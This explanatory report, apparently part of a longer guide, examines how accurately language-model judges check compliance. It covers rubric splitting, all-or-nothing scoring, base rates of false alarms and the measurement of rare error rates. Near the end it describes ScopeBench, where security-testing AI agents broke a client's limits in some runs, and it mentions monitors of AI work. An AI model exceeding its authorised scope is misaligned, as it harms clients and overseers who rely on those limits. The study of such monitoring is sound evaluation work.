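Another benchmark with the all-or-nothing rule allows a better estimate, because attorneys checked its judge. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about American law, with an average of 9.4 criteria each. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. Before the main test, three attorneys and the judge, GPT-5.4, assessed 45 answers on a total of 341 criteria. The attorneys' majority verdict was the expert label.

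The judge agreed with the attorneys on 87.4% of criteria. Counting "pass" as the positive, the paper reports a false-positive rate of 5.6% and a false-negative rate of 7.0%. These are shares of all criteria, since they add up to the 12.6% on which the judge disagreed. The attorneys passed 67.7% of criteria and failed 32.3%, so the judge's false-alarm rate, as defined here, was 7.0 / 67.7, or 10.3%, and its false-pass rate was 5.6 / 32.3, or 17.3%.

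If errors were independent, such a judge would fail 56% of fully correct answers with about 7.6 criteria each. In fact, it agreed with the attorneys on the overall verdict for 39 of the 45 answers. Given the published kappa of 0.71, it most plausibly failed two of 15 fully correct answers (13%) or four of 17 (24%). Its false alarms must have clustered in a few answers, or fallen mainly on answers that failed anyway because of other faults.

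These counts also make it possible to correct the main result for the judge's errors. If the judge was about as accurate in the main evaluation as in the test with the attorneys, between 40% and 52% of Opus 4.8's answers were fully correct, compared with the reported 42.9%. **Most of the reported failures were therefore real errors by the model.** The estimate is rough because it depends on only six disagreements, but other evidence supports this conclusion. In about 41% of all failures, the answer missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion.

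The results also confirm that answers pass less often when there are more criteria. Across all the models, 41.8% of answers passed when the question had six criteria or fewer, and 15.2% when it had 13 or more. The same questions also tended to be easy or hard for most of the models, which would make failures cluster in the same tasks. These results don't show how accurate the judges are on Harvey's tasks, which have more than six times as many criteria and call for long documents instead of answers to a question.

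Attorneys who agree on what the work contains may still disagree on whether it is good. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) names Harvey's benchmark among those that treat legal work as either right or wrong, although experts can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. A checklist based on one lawyer's solution could fail another lawyer's equally defensible answer, even if neither the agent nor the judge made a mistake.

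German exam law has rules about this, which Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, applies to automatic graders of legal answers. An examiner must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. An examiner also must not count the same error again in later steps that follow from it. The second rule would raise an agent's score on individual criteria, because the agent would no longer fail several of them for overlooking one contract. It would not change the all-or-nothing verdict, since the first error already fails the task. Nagl found no tests of automatic legal graders on either defensible alternatives or errors that follow from earlier ones.

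## Is it better to check requirements one by one or together?

Checking requirements "one by one" can mean any of three separate choices. The first is whether to split the rule into sub-requirements. If it is split, the second is whether to send the judge each sub-requirement in its own call or the full list at once. The third is whether to combine the answers with a fixed formula, such as the all-or-nothing rule, or leave the overall verdict to the judge. For example, an inspector could split the data-loss rule into four questions, put all four in one call, and use ordinary code to determine whether the retailer passes.

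*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used prompts that vary these choices separately. One prompt contained a single requirement and asked whether the text met it. Another contained the full list and asked for a yes or no on each item. A third contained the full list but asked only for the fraction met, such as "2/3", so the judge had to count them itself. Many other studies change two of these things at once, so their results can seem to conflict when they tested different things.

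### One call or many?

The strongest evidence for separate calls comes from Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*. Their benchmark has 3,486 items, each made up of an instruction to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply and one requirement, such as putting a list in date order. On a sample of these items, they compared checking each requirement in a separate call with checking all the requirements together in one call. They tried both methods with and without asking the judge to write out its reasoning first. The table gives balanced accuracy.

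| Items | Reasoning | Qwen2.5-32B, separate calls | Qwen2.5-32B, one pass | GPT-4.1, separate calls | GPT-4.1, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 69.0% | 61.0% | 75.5% | 63.4% |
| All | Yes | 77.4% | 69.9% | 82.2% | 70.4% |
| Easy | Yes | 88.0% | 77.2% | 95.7% | 79.8% |
| Hard | Yes | 62.8% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 59.0% |

Checking each requirement in a separate call was better than checking them together by 7 to 12 points overall, and having the judge write out its reasoning added another 7 to 9 points with either method. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to overlook a requirement when it checks many at once.

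However, the labelling method exaggerates the gap. Four models, including GPT-4.1, first judged each full list in one pass, and the researchers discarded every requirement on which all four agreed. The models then judged the remaining requirements one at a time. If all four agreed, their answer became the label and the item went into the easy set. So for every easy item, at least one model's single-pass answer had differed from the label, and GPT-4.1's one-at-a-time answer had helped set that label. GPT-4.1's score of 95.7% when it judged these items one at a time again is therefore not surprising.

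The hard items, on which the four models had disagreed both times, give a fairer comparison. Two other models settled the labels after reading the four models' reasons. On these items, separate calls were only 4 to 5 points better, and neither method did much better than chance. On hard items about a chatbot's standing instructions, both judges did better with the whole list.

Pan and colleagues also left requirements that cause little trouble out of the benchmark, keeping about a sixth of the original 20,685. If the two methods did equally well on the rest, an advantage of 7 to 12 points on the benchmark would be only one or two points over the whole collection.

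A test of newer judges found no consistent advantage in checking requirements together. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a requirement. The texts included essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Giving the judge the whole list of requirements at once raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. The gains for Luna and Gemini came entirely from one set of essays by English learners. Without those essays, the whole list lowered both models' accuracy by less than a point.

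The two setups were similarly accurate on average but sometimes gave different verdicts. Switching between separate calls and a single call for the whole list changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Some of this was ordinary instability, since repeating a sample of the whole-list requests changed 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts, respectively. Still, a company could fail a requirement under one setup and pass it under the other.

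These texts were mostly short and had at most ten requirements each, so the results may not apply to a long compliance file. The length of the evidence probably matters more than the number of questions, since RuVerBench's judges did worse with batching on long coding records but about the same on the shorter research reports.

Checking requirements one by one took Rao and Callison-Burch 4.9 times as many requests as checking them together, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Much of the cost comes from the judge's written output, and the judge has to reason about every requirement either way.

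Checking requirements one by one may also have a small disadvantage when a judge assesses its own text. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured their own output slightly more when shown one requirement at a time, and suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure. This could matter to a company that uses the same model to draft and check its documentation.

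### RAND's case for a single rubric

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared ways of getting a language model to score open-ended work. It recommends giving the model one complete rubric and asking for one score, which seems to be the opposite of what Pan and colleagues concluded.

They used four sets of material that people had already graded: school essays, answers to advanced biology questions, chatbot replies to harmful requests, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. They measured accuracy by normalized mean absolute error, where lower is better. This is the average distance between the model's score and the human one, as a share of the scoring scale.

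The main reported result, that a single rubric reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly shows the benefit of a better model. It compares newer models with weaker ones that also used a single rubric. The reduction was about 9 points on the DNA logs, compared with GPT-4.1 nano, and 21 to 25 points on the harmful requests, compared with Prometheus, an older model trained for grading.

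The full results contain the evidence about splitting. The table gives the range of errors across the same five models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku).

| Material | How the rubric was split | Error with one rubric | Error with split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Weighted criteria | 11.9–13.6% | 13.6–18.0% |
| Harmful requests | Weighted criteria | 9.8–14.6% | 19.6–38.7% |
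| Biology answers | Separate yes-or-no calls | 12.0–26.3% | 13.6–15.5% |
| DNA-ordering logs | Separate yes-or-no calls | 3.8–10.5% | 7.6–13.1% |

Splitting the judgment into weighted criteria made every model worse, by up to 4 points on essays and by 9 to 25 points on harmful requests. Checking each requirement in a separate yes-or-no call also increased every model's error on the DNA logs. On the biology answers, separate calls reduced error for the three smaller models, most of all for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the full rubric, but differences that small could be chance with only 48 answers.

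The biology test is the closest of the four to a compliance checklist, because the experts scored each item 0 or 1 and added up the points. It is also the only test where checking items one by one helped any model. For essays, the experts gave a single score for the whole piece, which did not have to equal a sum of separate points.

The poor results with weighted criteria may also be due to the particular criteria and weights used. Another model, o4-mini, wrote the criteria, and the researchers set the weights using artificial examples. They suspect the weights fitted those examples too closely.

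*DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, somewhat supports the idea that better criteria would help. Judges' scores correlated less well with experts' scores when the researchers split the rubric into many detailed items. When they kept those items and added expert guidance on what to look for in each task, the correlation rose above its original level.

### How better answers can produce a worse verdict

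Pan and colleagues measured whether each answer was right, while Dev and colleagues measured how close the final score was to the experts' score. Checking each requirement in a separate call can improve the individual answers, but the formula that combines them can still make the final score worse.

Suppose a compliant company faces ten requirements, and checking each one in a separate call reduces the judge's false-alarm rate from 8% to 5% per requirement. If errors are independent, the share of compliant companies that pass under the all-or-nothing rule rises from 43% to 60%. If another judge read the same file, gave only an overall verdict and wrongly failed 20% of compliant companies, it would pass 80% of them, although it may be no better at any single requirement.

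If the overall verdict has a false-alarm rate A, then k separate checks do equally well on compliant cases only when the rate on each is

a = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/k)

To match an overall false-alarm rate of 20%, a judge needs a rate of 2.2% on each of ten checks, or 0.4% on each of 57.

An overall reading can do better because the judge can give less weight to a point it doubts. Suppose the retailer's notice tells customers to watch their bank statements and change their passwords, but does not mention freezing their credit. A judge might lean only slightly towards calling this inadequate. If it must answer yes or no on this point, it reports a failure, and the formula counts that failure as heavily as sending no notice at all. A judge that gives one verdict on the whole file can decide that the point is too weak to matter. This is probably why the judge in Asgari and colleagues' study passed many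 more faithful answers when it read the ten checks as one paragraph.

Such doubtful points often come from partly met requirements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with human experts on 89% to 98% of the items the experts had marked as unmet, but were stricter than the experts overall. The paper suggests that judges and experts treat partial fulfilment differently.

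The scoring formula affects how much harm the judge's errors do. In an average, a false alarm on one item and a false pass on another can cancel out, but a consistent bias remains. A judge that wrongly fails 10% of met requirements will give fully compliant work an average score of 90%, whether the list has five items or fifty. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a false pass can't make up for a false alarm, and a longer list makes it more likely that compliant work will fail. RAND's weighted criteria were therefore a milder test of the judge than most compliance checks would be.

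*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) concludes that splitting a rubric does not reliably improve agreement with people, and that the complexity of the criteria and the way their scores are combined matter more. On one of its tasks, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.536 with a whole rubric and 0.167 with a split one.

However, an overall reading may lead a judge to discount real failures as well as doubtful ones. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested whether judges could detect faults in the work of AI research agents, found that every model detected them more accurately with detailed judging than with overall judging.

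### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

A judge left to combine the criteria itself may do so inconsistently. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions for chatbots. For each question, a judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict in the same reply.

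The researchers then tried to predict the overall score from the other five:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + remainder

They chose the weights that gave the best predictions, and also tried a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. The table shows how much of the variation in overall scores the better version left unexplained. This would be zero if a judge always applied the same weights.

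| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that these judges did not apply the rubric as instructed, which seems right for the worst results. But some of the unexplained variation is legitimate, because the instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for each subject. A judge that gave more weight to safety on a medical question and to correctness on a mathematical one would be following the instructions, yet one set of weights could not fully predict its verdicts. The judges are also old and mostly small, so current ones may be more consistent.

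Another problem was that most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, so an answer that did well on style nearly always did well on correctness. The judges may have scored each answer's overall quality five times instead of assessing the five criteria separately. Asking about each criterion in its own call changed the scores a great deal but left the ranking of the chatbots much the same, so it did not obviously solve the problem.

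An inconsistent verdict is much easier to spot under the all-or-nothing rule because there are no weights to estimate. If a judge marks one requirement as unmet, an overall verdict of "compliant" contradicts that answer. A line of code can find every such case if the judge returns both the separate answers and the overall verdict.

### Choosing a method

How to combine the answers should usually depend on the law. If each duty is binding, as in the data-loss rule, the inspector should check the duties separately and apply the all-or-nothing rule. A judge that overlooks a late notice because the rest of the file is good has excused a breach without the authority to do so. Other duties call for an overall assessment. Whether advice is "adequate" depends on everything in the notice, and an inspector who turns "adequate" into a list of ten required tips will fail notices that the law allows.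 For a rule with both kinds of duty, it makes sense to assess each open-ended duty as a whole and then apply the all-or-nothing rule across all the duties.

Checking each requirement in a separate call is safer when the evidence is long or the model is small. For a short document and a strong judge, one call with a separate answer for each requirement is likely to be about as accurate, and it saved Rao and Callison-Burch 19% to 45% of the cost. A single overall score may be enough when the aim is only to rank work by general quality, as with school essays.

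A single score is rarely enough for a company that faces a penalty. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that such a score cannot show the reasons behind it. A retailer that learns only that it scored 2 out of 5 has no specific finding to dispute. If it is told that its notice gave inadequate advice, it can point to the second page, where the advice continues. If that was the only failed requirement, correcting the mistake must change the result, because the formula fails a company only for unmet requirements.

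A judge can also write reasons for an overall verdict, but the retailer could refute one of them and still not know whether the verdict would change. Feuer and colleagues' results suggest that the judge's own scores might not show this either. An inspector who uses an overall reading for a word like "adequate" should therefore record the result as a finding on that duty alone, with the passages that support it. The company can then challenge that finding without disputing the whole assessment.

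## Why can rare false positives outnumber real violations?

If nearly all companies comply with a rule, a judge that wrongly flags a tiny share of them can still raise more false alarms than there are real violations. An inspector who needs to know how likely a reported violation is to be real therefore can't rely on a low false-alarm rate alone, as the example of the 100 notices showed.

Let p be the prevalence, A the share of compliant cases that the judge wrongly flags, and B the share of violating cases that it wrongly passes. Real violations that it flags then make up p × (1 − B) of all cases, and false flags make up (1 − p) × A. The precision of flags is the first figure divided by the sum of the two:

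precision = p × (1 − B) / (p × (1 − B) + (1 − p) × A)

Dividing the real flags by the false ones gives a simpler version:

real flags / false flags = ((1 − B) / A) × (p / (1 − p))

The ratio of real to false flags depends on both the judge and the share of companies that are violators. Suppose a judge is ten times as likely to flag a violator as a compliant company. If one company in 50 is a violator, there are 49 compliant companies for each violator, and about five false flags for each real one. Real flags would outnumber false ones ten to one only if half of the companies were violators. Assuming that ratio regardless of the share of violators is a mistake that *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) identifies as the prosecutor's fallacy, after the courtroom error of treating a rare coincidence as near-proof of guilt.

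### Ten thousand files

Suppose a regulator uses a judge that checks each of 10,000 files against 20 sub-requirements, and 2% of the files contain exactly one violation. On each check, the judge has a false-alarm rate (a) of 0.5% and a false-pass rate (b) of 10%, and its errors are independent. Few of the judges described so far had a false-alarm rate that low.

Of the 10,000 files, 9,800 are compliant. The judge gets all 20 checks right on 0.995^20, or 90.5%, of these, and wrongly flags the other 9.5%, or 935 files. The remaining 200 files contain a violation. By the earlier formula for a single hidden violation, the judge passes 0.1 × 0.995^19, or 9.1%, of these, which is 18 files, and flags the other 182. It therefore flags 1,117 files in total, and only 16% of them contain a violation.

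The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | False flags | Real flags | Precision | Violators passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 935 | 182 | 16% | 18 |
| Prevalence rises from 2% to 20% | 763 | 1,818 | 70% | 182 |
| a falls from 0.5% to 0.05% | 98 | 180 | 65% | 20 |
| b falls from 10% to 1% | 935 | 198 | 17% | 2 |

In the second row, the judge is no more accurate than before, but most of the cases it flags are now real violations. A regulator that tests a judge on companies with complaints against them, and then runs it on every company, should expect precision to fall sharply.

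The result looks less surprising if we count checks instead of files. The 10,000 files contain 200,000 checks, and only 200 of them, or 0.1%, concern an unmet requirement. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% therefore produces about 1,000 false alarms, five times the number of unmet requirements.

If the false alarms all fell in the same files instead of occurring independently, the judge would flag only 49 compliant companies, and nearly four-fifths of its flags would be correct.

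Some papers use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong. In this example that share is 84%, although the judge wrongly flags only 9.5% of compliant files. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI systems that look for faults in scientific papers, uses the term this way. On one set of papers, a more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9. But it also reduced its total flags from 131 to 69, so the "false-positive rate" rose from 9% to 13%.

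### One model, two levels of precision

Texas police crash reports show the effect of prevalence in real data. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) looked for crashes that involved a pregnant person. A keyword search picked out 6,840 of about five million reports. Jev, a model that answers set questions about a text with a probability, then confirmed 5,333 of them. A human check of 174 of the 6,840 reports found no false alarms.

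The same model read 499,306 reports that the keyword search had not picked out, and flagged 45. People checked 42 of those and confirmed 14. Two-thirds of the checked flags were wrong, although the model raised a false alarm on only about one report in 18,000.

About 78% of the reports in the first group really did involve a pregnancy, compared with about 0.003% in the second. The first group had only about 1,500 reports without one, so a false-alarm rate of one in 18,000 would most likely have produced no false alarms there at all. The model could therefore have been equally accurate on both groups. (Whether a report mentions a pregnancy is also an easier question than most in compliance, so few judges are likely to match that rate.)

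### Why catching more violations barely helps

Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been running for over a year. Each day, the system draws a sample that favours widely seen and risky content, and a language model labels each item against the written policy. The system then reweights the results to represent all views.

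Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the detections are false. The table shows the calculation for a million views, of which 1,000 go to violating content.

| False-pass rate | False-alarm rate | Real detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
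| 0% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 900 | 500 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

If the model already catches 90% of the 1,000 violations in a million views, catching the rest would add only 100 true positives, while any of the other 999,000 views could produce a false alarm. Halving the false-alarm rate therefore improves precision much more than catching every violation would. This is why Dobi and colleagues adjust the model's instructions to minimise false alarms, while requiring it to still catch enough violations.

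These figures are illustrative, since Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence confidential. Human experts found that the false alarms usually came close to breaking the policy. That makes them less worrying for Pinterest, which uses these labels only for measurement and not to act against users. They would matter more to a regulator, which can't fine a company for coming close to a violation.

Medical testing has the same problem. In a survey of Melbourne blood donors in late 2020, 77 of 4,799 samples tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The test had given three false positives on 800 samples from before the pandemic. At that rate, about 18 of the 77 positives would be false. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between measured and true prevalence depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate when a condition is very rare, and on how many cases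 the test misses when nearly everyone has the condition.

Attempts to catch more violations often also raise the false-alarm rate. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well language models detect made-up or incorrect references in scientific papers, and treats 2% as a realistic share of bad references. The table gives some of the results, with precision calculated at two levels of prevalence.

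| Model | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Precision at 2% | Precision at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 25% |

Gemini missed more than half of the bad references but had the highest precision of these models. Access to databases helped GPT-5.1 catch 13 percentage points more of the bad references. Its precision didn't improve, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it, and many real papers are missing from at least one. With a similar tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99% of bad references instead of 78%, but its precision when 2% of references were bad fell from about 11% to 4%.

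More than half of the references in the test were bad, so about 87% of Opus's flags were correct. Precision on real papers would be much lower. The false-alarm rates are less certain, because rewording the prompt changed them by 10 to 37 percentage points, and newer models may do better.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict harmful behaviour before it happens, avoids this problem by reporting precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. At that prevalence, a model that catches three-quarters of the violations needs a false-alarm rate of at most 2.8% for 70% of its flags to be right. If the model catches every violation, that limit rises only to 3.7%.

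### What false alarms do to people

A judge with a precision of 16% can still be useful for choosing which files people should check. In the example with 10,000 files, inspectors would find about 180 of the 200 violations by checking only the 1,117 flagged files. Queensland's traffic cameras use AI in this way to detect drivers who are holding phones or not wearing seatbelts, though the AI analyses images and is not a language model. According to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, the AI reduced the number of cases that needed human review by 98%. People at the camera company and the state revenue office reviewed flagged cases before the state issued 114,000 fines in 2024.

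Reviewers have to spend time checking false flags. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that people take about 20 minutes to check one automated warning about a software bug. At that speed, checking the 935 false flags would take 312 hours, or almost eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Checking a flag about a company's compliance could easily take longer.

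Reviewers may also stop taking flags seriously. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check other AI systems' work, warns that false alarms use up supervisors' time and erode their trust. In its tests, half of the work was flawed. Giving the checking models a detailed record of how the work was done reduced the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of sound work they flagged from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 items, that is seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. If only 2% of the work were flawed, the same changes in error rates would prevent about 0.3 misses and add about 206 false alarms per 1,000 items.

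In early 2026, the team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after an influx of AI-generated reports. ITPro reported that the team had received 20 reports since the start of the year and that none described an actual vulnerability, though some identified other bugs. The case shows that a team that receives too many false reports may end rewards that also encourage people to report real flaws. It does not measure a judge's accuracy, because people submitted the reports.

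A false alarm can also harm the person or company it accuses. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICLR used automated software to look for made-up references in submissions. The organisers say the software had a "significant false positive rate" and give the example of authors who had translated a foreign paper's title into English (ICLR, 2026). The conference rejected a paper with flagged references only after at least three people had reviewed it, and authors could appeal.

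The company GPTZero says its reference checker is more than 99% accurate, but Fortune (2026) reports that a human expert still reviewed every reference it flagged at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. The review was sensible because even a low error rate could have produced almost as many false accusations as real cases. GPTZero found made-up references in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers, and if its tool had wrongly flagged just 1% of the others, it would have added about 48 papers.

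A second language model may not adequately replace human reviewers. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested an AI auditor on the work of a chain of AI agents, after telling it that there might be no defect. The auditor blamed an agent 62.6% of the time when nothing was wrong but one of the agents had raised a false alarm, compared with 40.4% of the time when there was a real defect.

People can suffer serious losses when officials act on a model's labels. In 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, after using ChatGPT to identify projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that one of the projects ChatGPT labelled as related was an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. In May 2026, a federal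 judge ruled the cancellations unconstitutional and rejected the argument that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for the classifications. The ruling did not depend on ChatGPT's error rate, and these errors were not rare, but the case suggests that a regulator can't avoid responsibility for an accusation by blaming the model.

### When "false positive" means a false pass

Under the other meaning of the term, the question is how many of the judge's passes are wrong. Their share is:

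p × B / (p × B + (1 − p) × (1 − A))

In the original example, the judge passes 8,883 files, and only 18 of them, or 0.2%, contain a violation. The regulator could truthfully say that 99.8% of the companies it cleared were compliant, but this figure is a poor measure of the judge's accuracy. It would still be 99.0% if the judge missed half of all violations instead of a tenth, and 98% if the judge passed every file without reading it. Passes become unreliable only when violations are common. If 80% of companies were violators and the judge's error rates stayed the same, 29% of the companies that passed would be violators.

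A random spot check of 100 passed files has less than a one-in-five chance of finding any of the 18 violators, and a 95% chance would require checking more than 1,300. Reviewing all 1,117 flagged files would turn up about 180 violations, while reviewing the same number of passed files would turn up about two. An inspector with limited time therefore has good reason to focus on the flagged files, but will then learn almost nothing about the violations the judge misses.

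Rafe and Das ran into this problem with the Texas crash reports. Missed pregnancies were too rare to find with a random sample of practical size, so they concentrated on the reports the model came closest to flagging. They had people read 1,446 unflagged reports in all, and none described a pregnancy. This is good evidence that the model missed few borderline cases, but a judge can also miss violations that it came nowhere near flagging, and this kind of search would probably overlook them. Estimating how many violations a judge misses takes more careful sampling.

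The 18 missed violators matter far out of proportion to their share of the passes, because they cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. If a violator fails to tell customers that their card numbers were lost, those customers won't know to cancel their cards. A false pass often ends the inquiry, whereas a false alarm usually leads to a review, where someone can correct it.

In 2026, the computational linguistics conference ACL found that more than 100 papers it had already accepted cited work that did not exist. Human reviewers had missed these references. The conference caught them only because it checked again before publication, using software to flag possible problems and experts to confirm them. It then rejected the papers. By contrast, a company that has passed an inspection may not face a second check for years, and its customers may trust it more because it passed.

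## How can a rare error rate be measured?

Suppose a judge wrongly fails a share r of met requirements, and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes no mistakes on n of them is (1 − r)^n. If experts check its verdicts on 200 met requirements and find no false alarms, r could be zero, but it could also be 1.5%, because a judge with that rate would get all 200 right about 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for r gives a simple approximation:

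highest plausible error rate = 3 / n

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial records no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval and recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* covers other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

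The last column of the table applies the highest plausible rate to a file with 20 independent checks under the all-or-nothing rule.

| Met requirements tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Compliant files that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 46% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Compliance studies usually have far fewer expert labels. Berger and colleagues used 100 requirements, Marino and colleagues 120 excerpts, and Sovrano and colleagues 130 answers. A judge could get a perfect score on any of these test sets and still wrongly fail a third of compliant files.

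Even 3,000 cases may not be enough. A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a judge with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases. Checks from the same file also provide less information than checks from different files if the judge's errors cluster within files.

The sample must also contain enough violations, because only violations can reveal false passes. If 2% of files contain one, a random sample of 200 files will have about four. A judge that catches all four could still miss up to 53% of violations, at 95% confidence. Finding 3,000 real violations at that rate would mean labelling 150,000 files. Planting violations takes much less work, but planted ones may be easier to spot than real ones.

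### Mistakes in the expert labels

When a judge rarely flags compliant files, the experts' mistakes can outnumber its false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 files contain a violation and the experts overlook 20 of them. The judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant files, which produces about 10 false alarms. It also flags 18 of the 20 overlooked violations, and these are counted as false alarms because the experts labeled those files compliant. The measured false-alarm rate is therefore 0.28%, almost three times the true rate.

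Careful reviewers can overlook far more than a tenth of problems. For *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people separately read 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a genuine defect. The reader who reported nine therefore missed at least six of 15 defective conversations.

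The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second expert re-examine every case on which the judge and the first expert disagree, without being told who gave which answer. In the example, that is about 46 of the 10,000 files. This would not reveal the two violations that both the judge and the first expert missed, so the second expert should also recheck a random sample of the cases on which they agreed. Pinterest asks three people to label each test item and uses the majority label, but Dobi and colleagues note that even a majority of three gives measurably different results from a single reviewer.

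### Reviewing only what the judge flagged

Experts often review only the problems that a judge reports. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 scientific papers. They rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. But the scientists did not assess faults that every reviewer had missed. There may be many such faults, since a typical AI reviewer raised only 27% of the points made by a given human reviewer, and a second human raised only 26%.

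To find false passes, someone has to review cases that the judge passed, as ASA's staff did with a sample of unflagged ads. But a simple random sample contains very few false passes when violations are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 files, a random sample of 800 from the 8,883 passed files would include only one or two of the 18 violators.

Stratified sampling does better by sampling more heavily from groups where violations are more likely. Suppose a simple risk score puts 883 of the passed files in a high-risk group with 15 of the violators, and the other 8,000 in a low-risk group with three. Inspectors review 400 files from each group. They will find about seven violators in the high-risk group and probably none in the other. They weight each reviewed file by the number of files it represents, which is 2.2 in the high-risk group and 20 in the low-risk group, and so estimate that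 the judge missed about 15 violators. Without the weights, finding seven violators in 800 files would lead them to estimate that it had missed 78.

Even if a sample of 400 files from the low-risk group contains no violators, the rule of three means that, at 95% confidence, there could still be up to about 60 among the group's 8,000 files.

Pinterest's daily sample also gives riskier items a higher chance of selection while leaving every item some chance. Dobi and colleagues report that this raised the share of violations in their samples by 6 to 11 times. Favouring risky items too strongly can make the estimate less precise, because the few sampled violations with low risk scores then get very large weights. In a simulation, using the fourth power of the risk score instead of the score itself made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide.

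*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) applies weights to an audit of a judge. The benchmark tests whether AI agents that probe systems for security flaws stay within the client's limits. In each task, a secret code lies beyond those limits, so an agent that submits the code must have broken them. Submitted codes proved a violation in 227 of 1,440 runs. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read the other 1,213 runs and reported a violation in 331.

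An expert then checked 50 of the runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had cleared, without seeing its verdicts. Fourteen of the flagged runs and all 50 cleared runs contained no violation. The raw counts give a false-alarm rate of 14 out of 64, or 22%. But each flagged run in the audit represents 6.6 runs and each cleared run represents 17.6, so the weighted rate is 9.5%.

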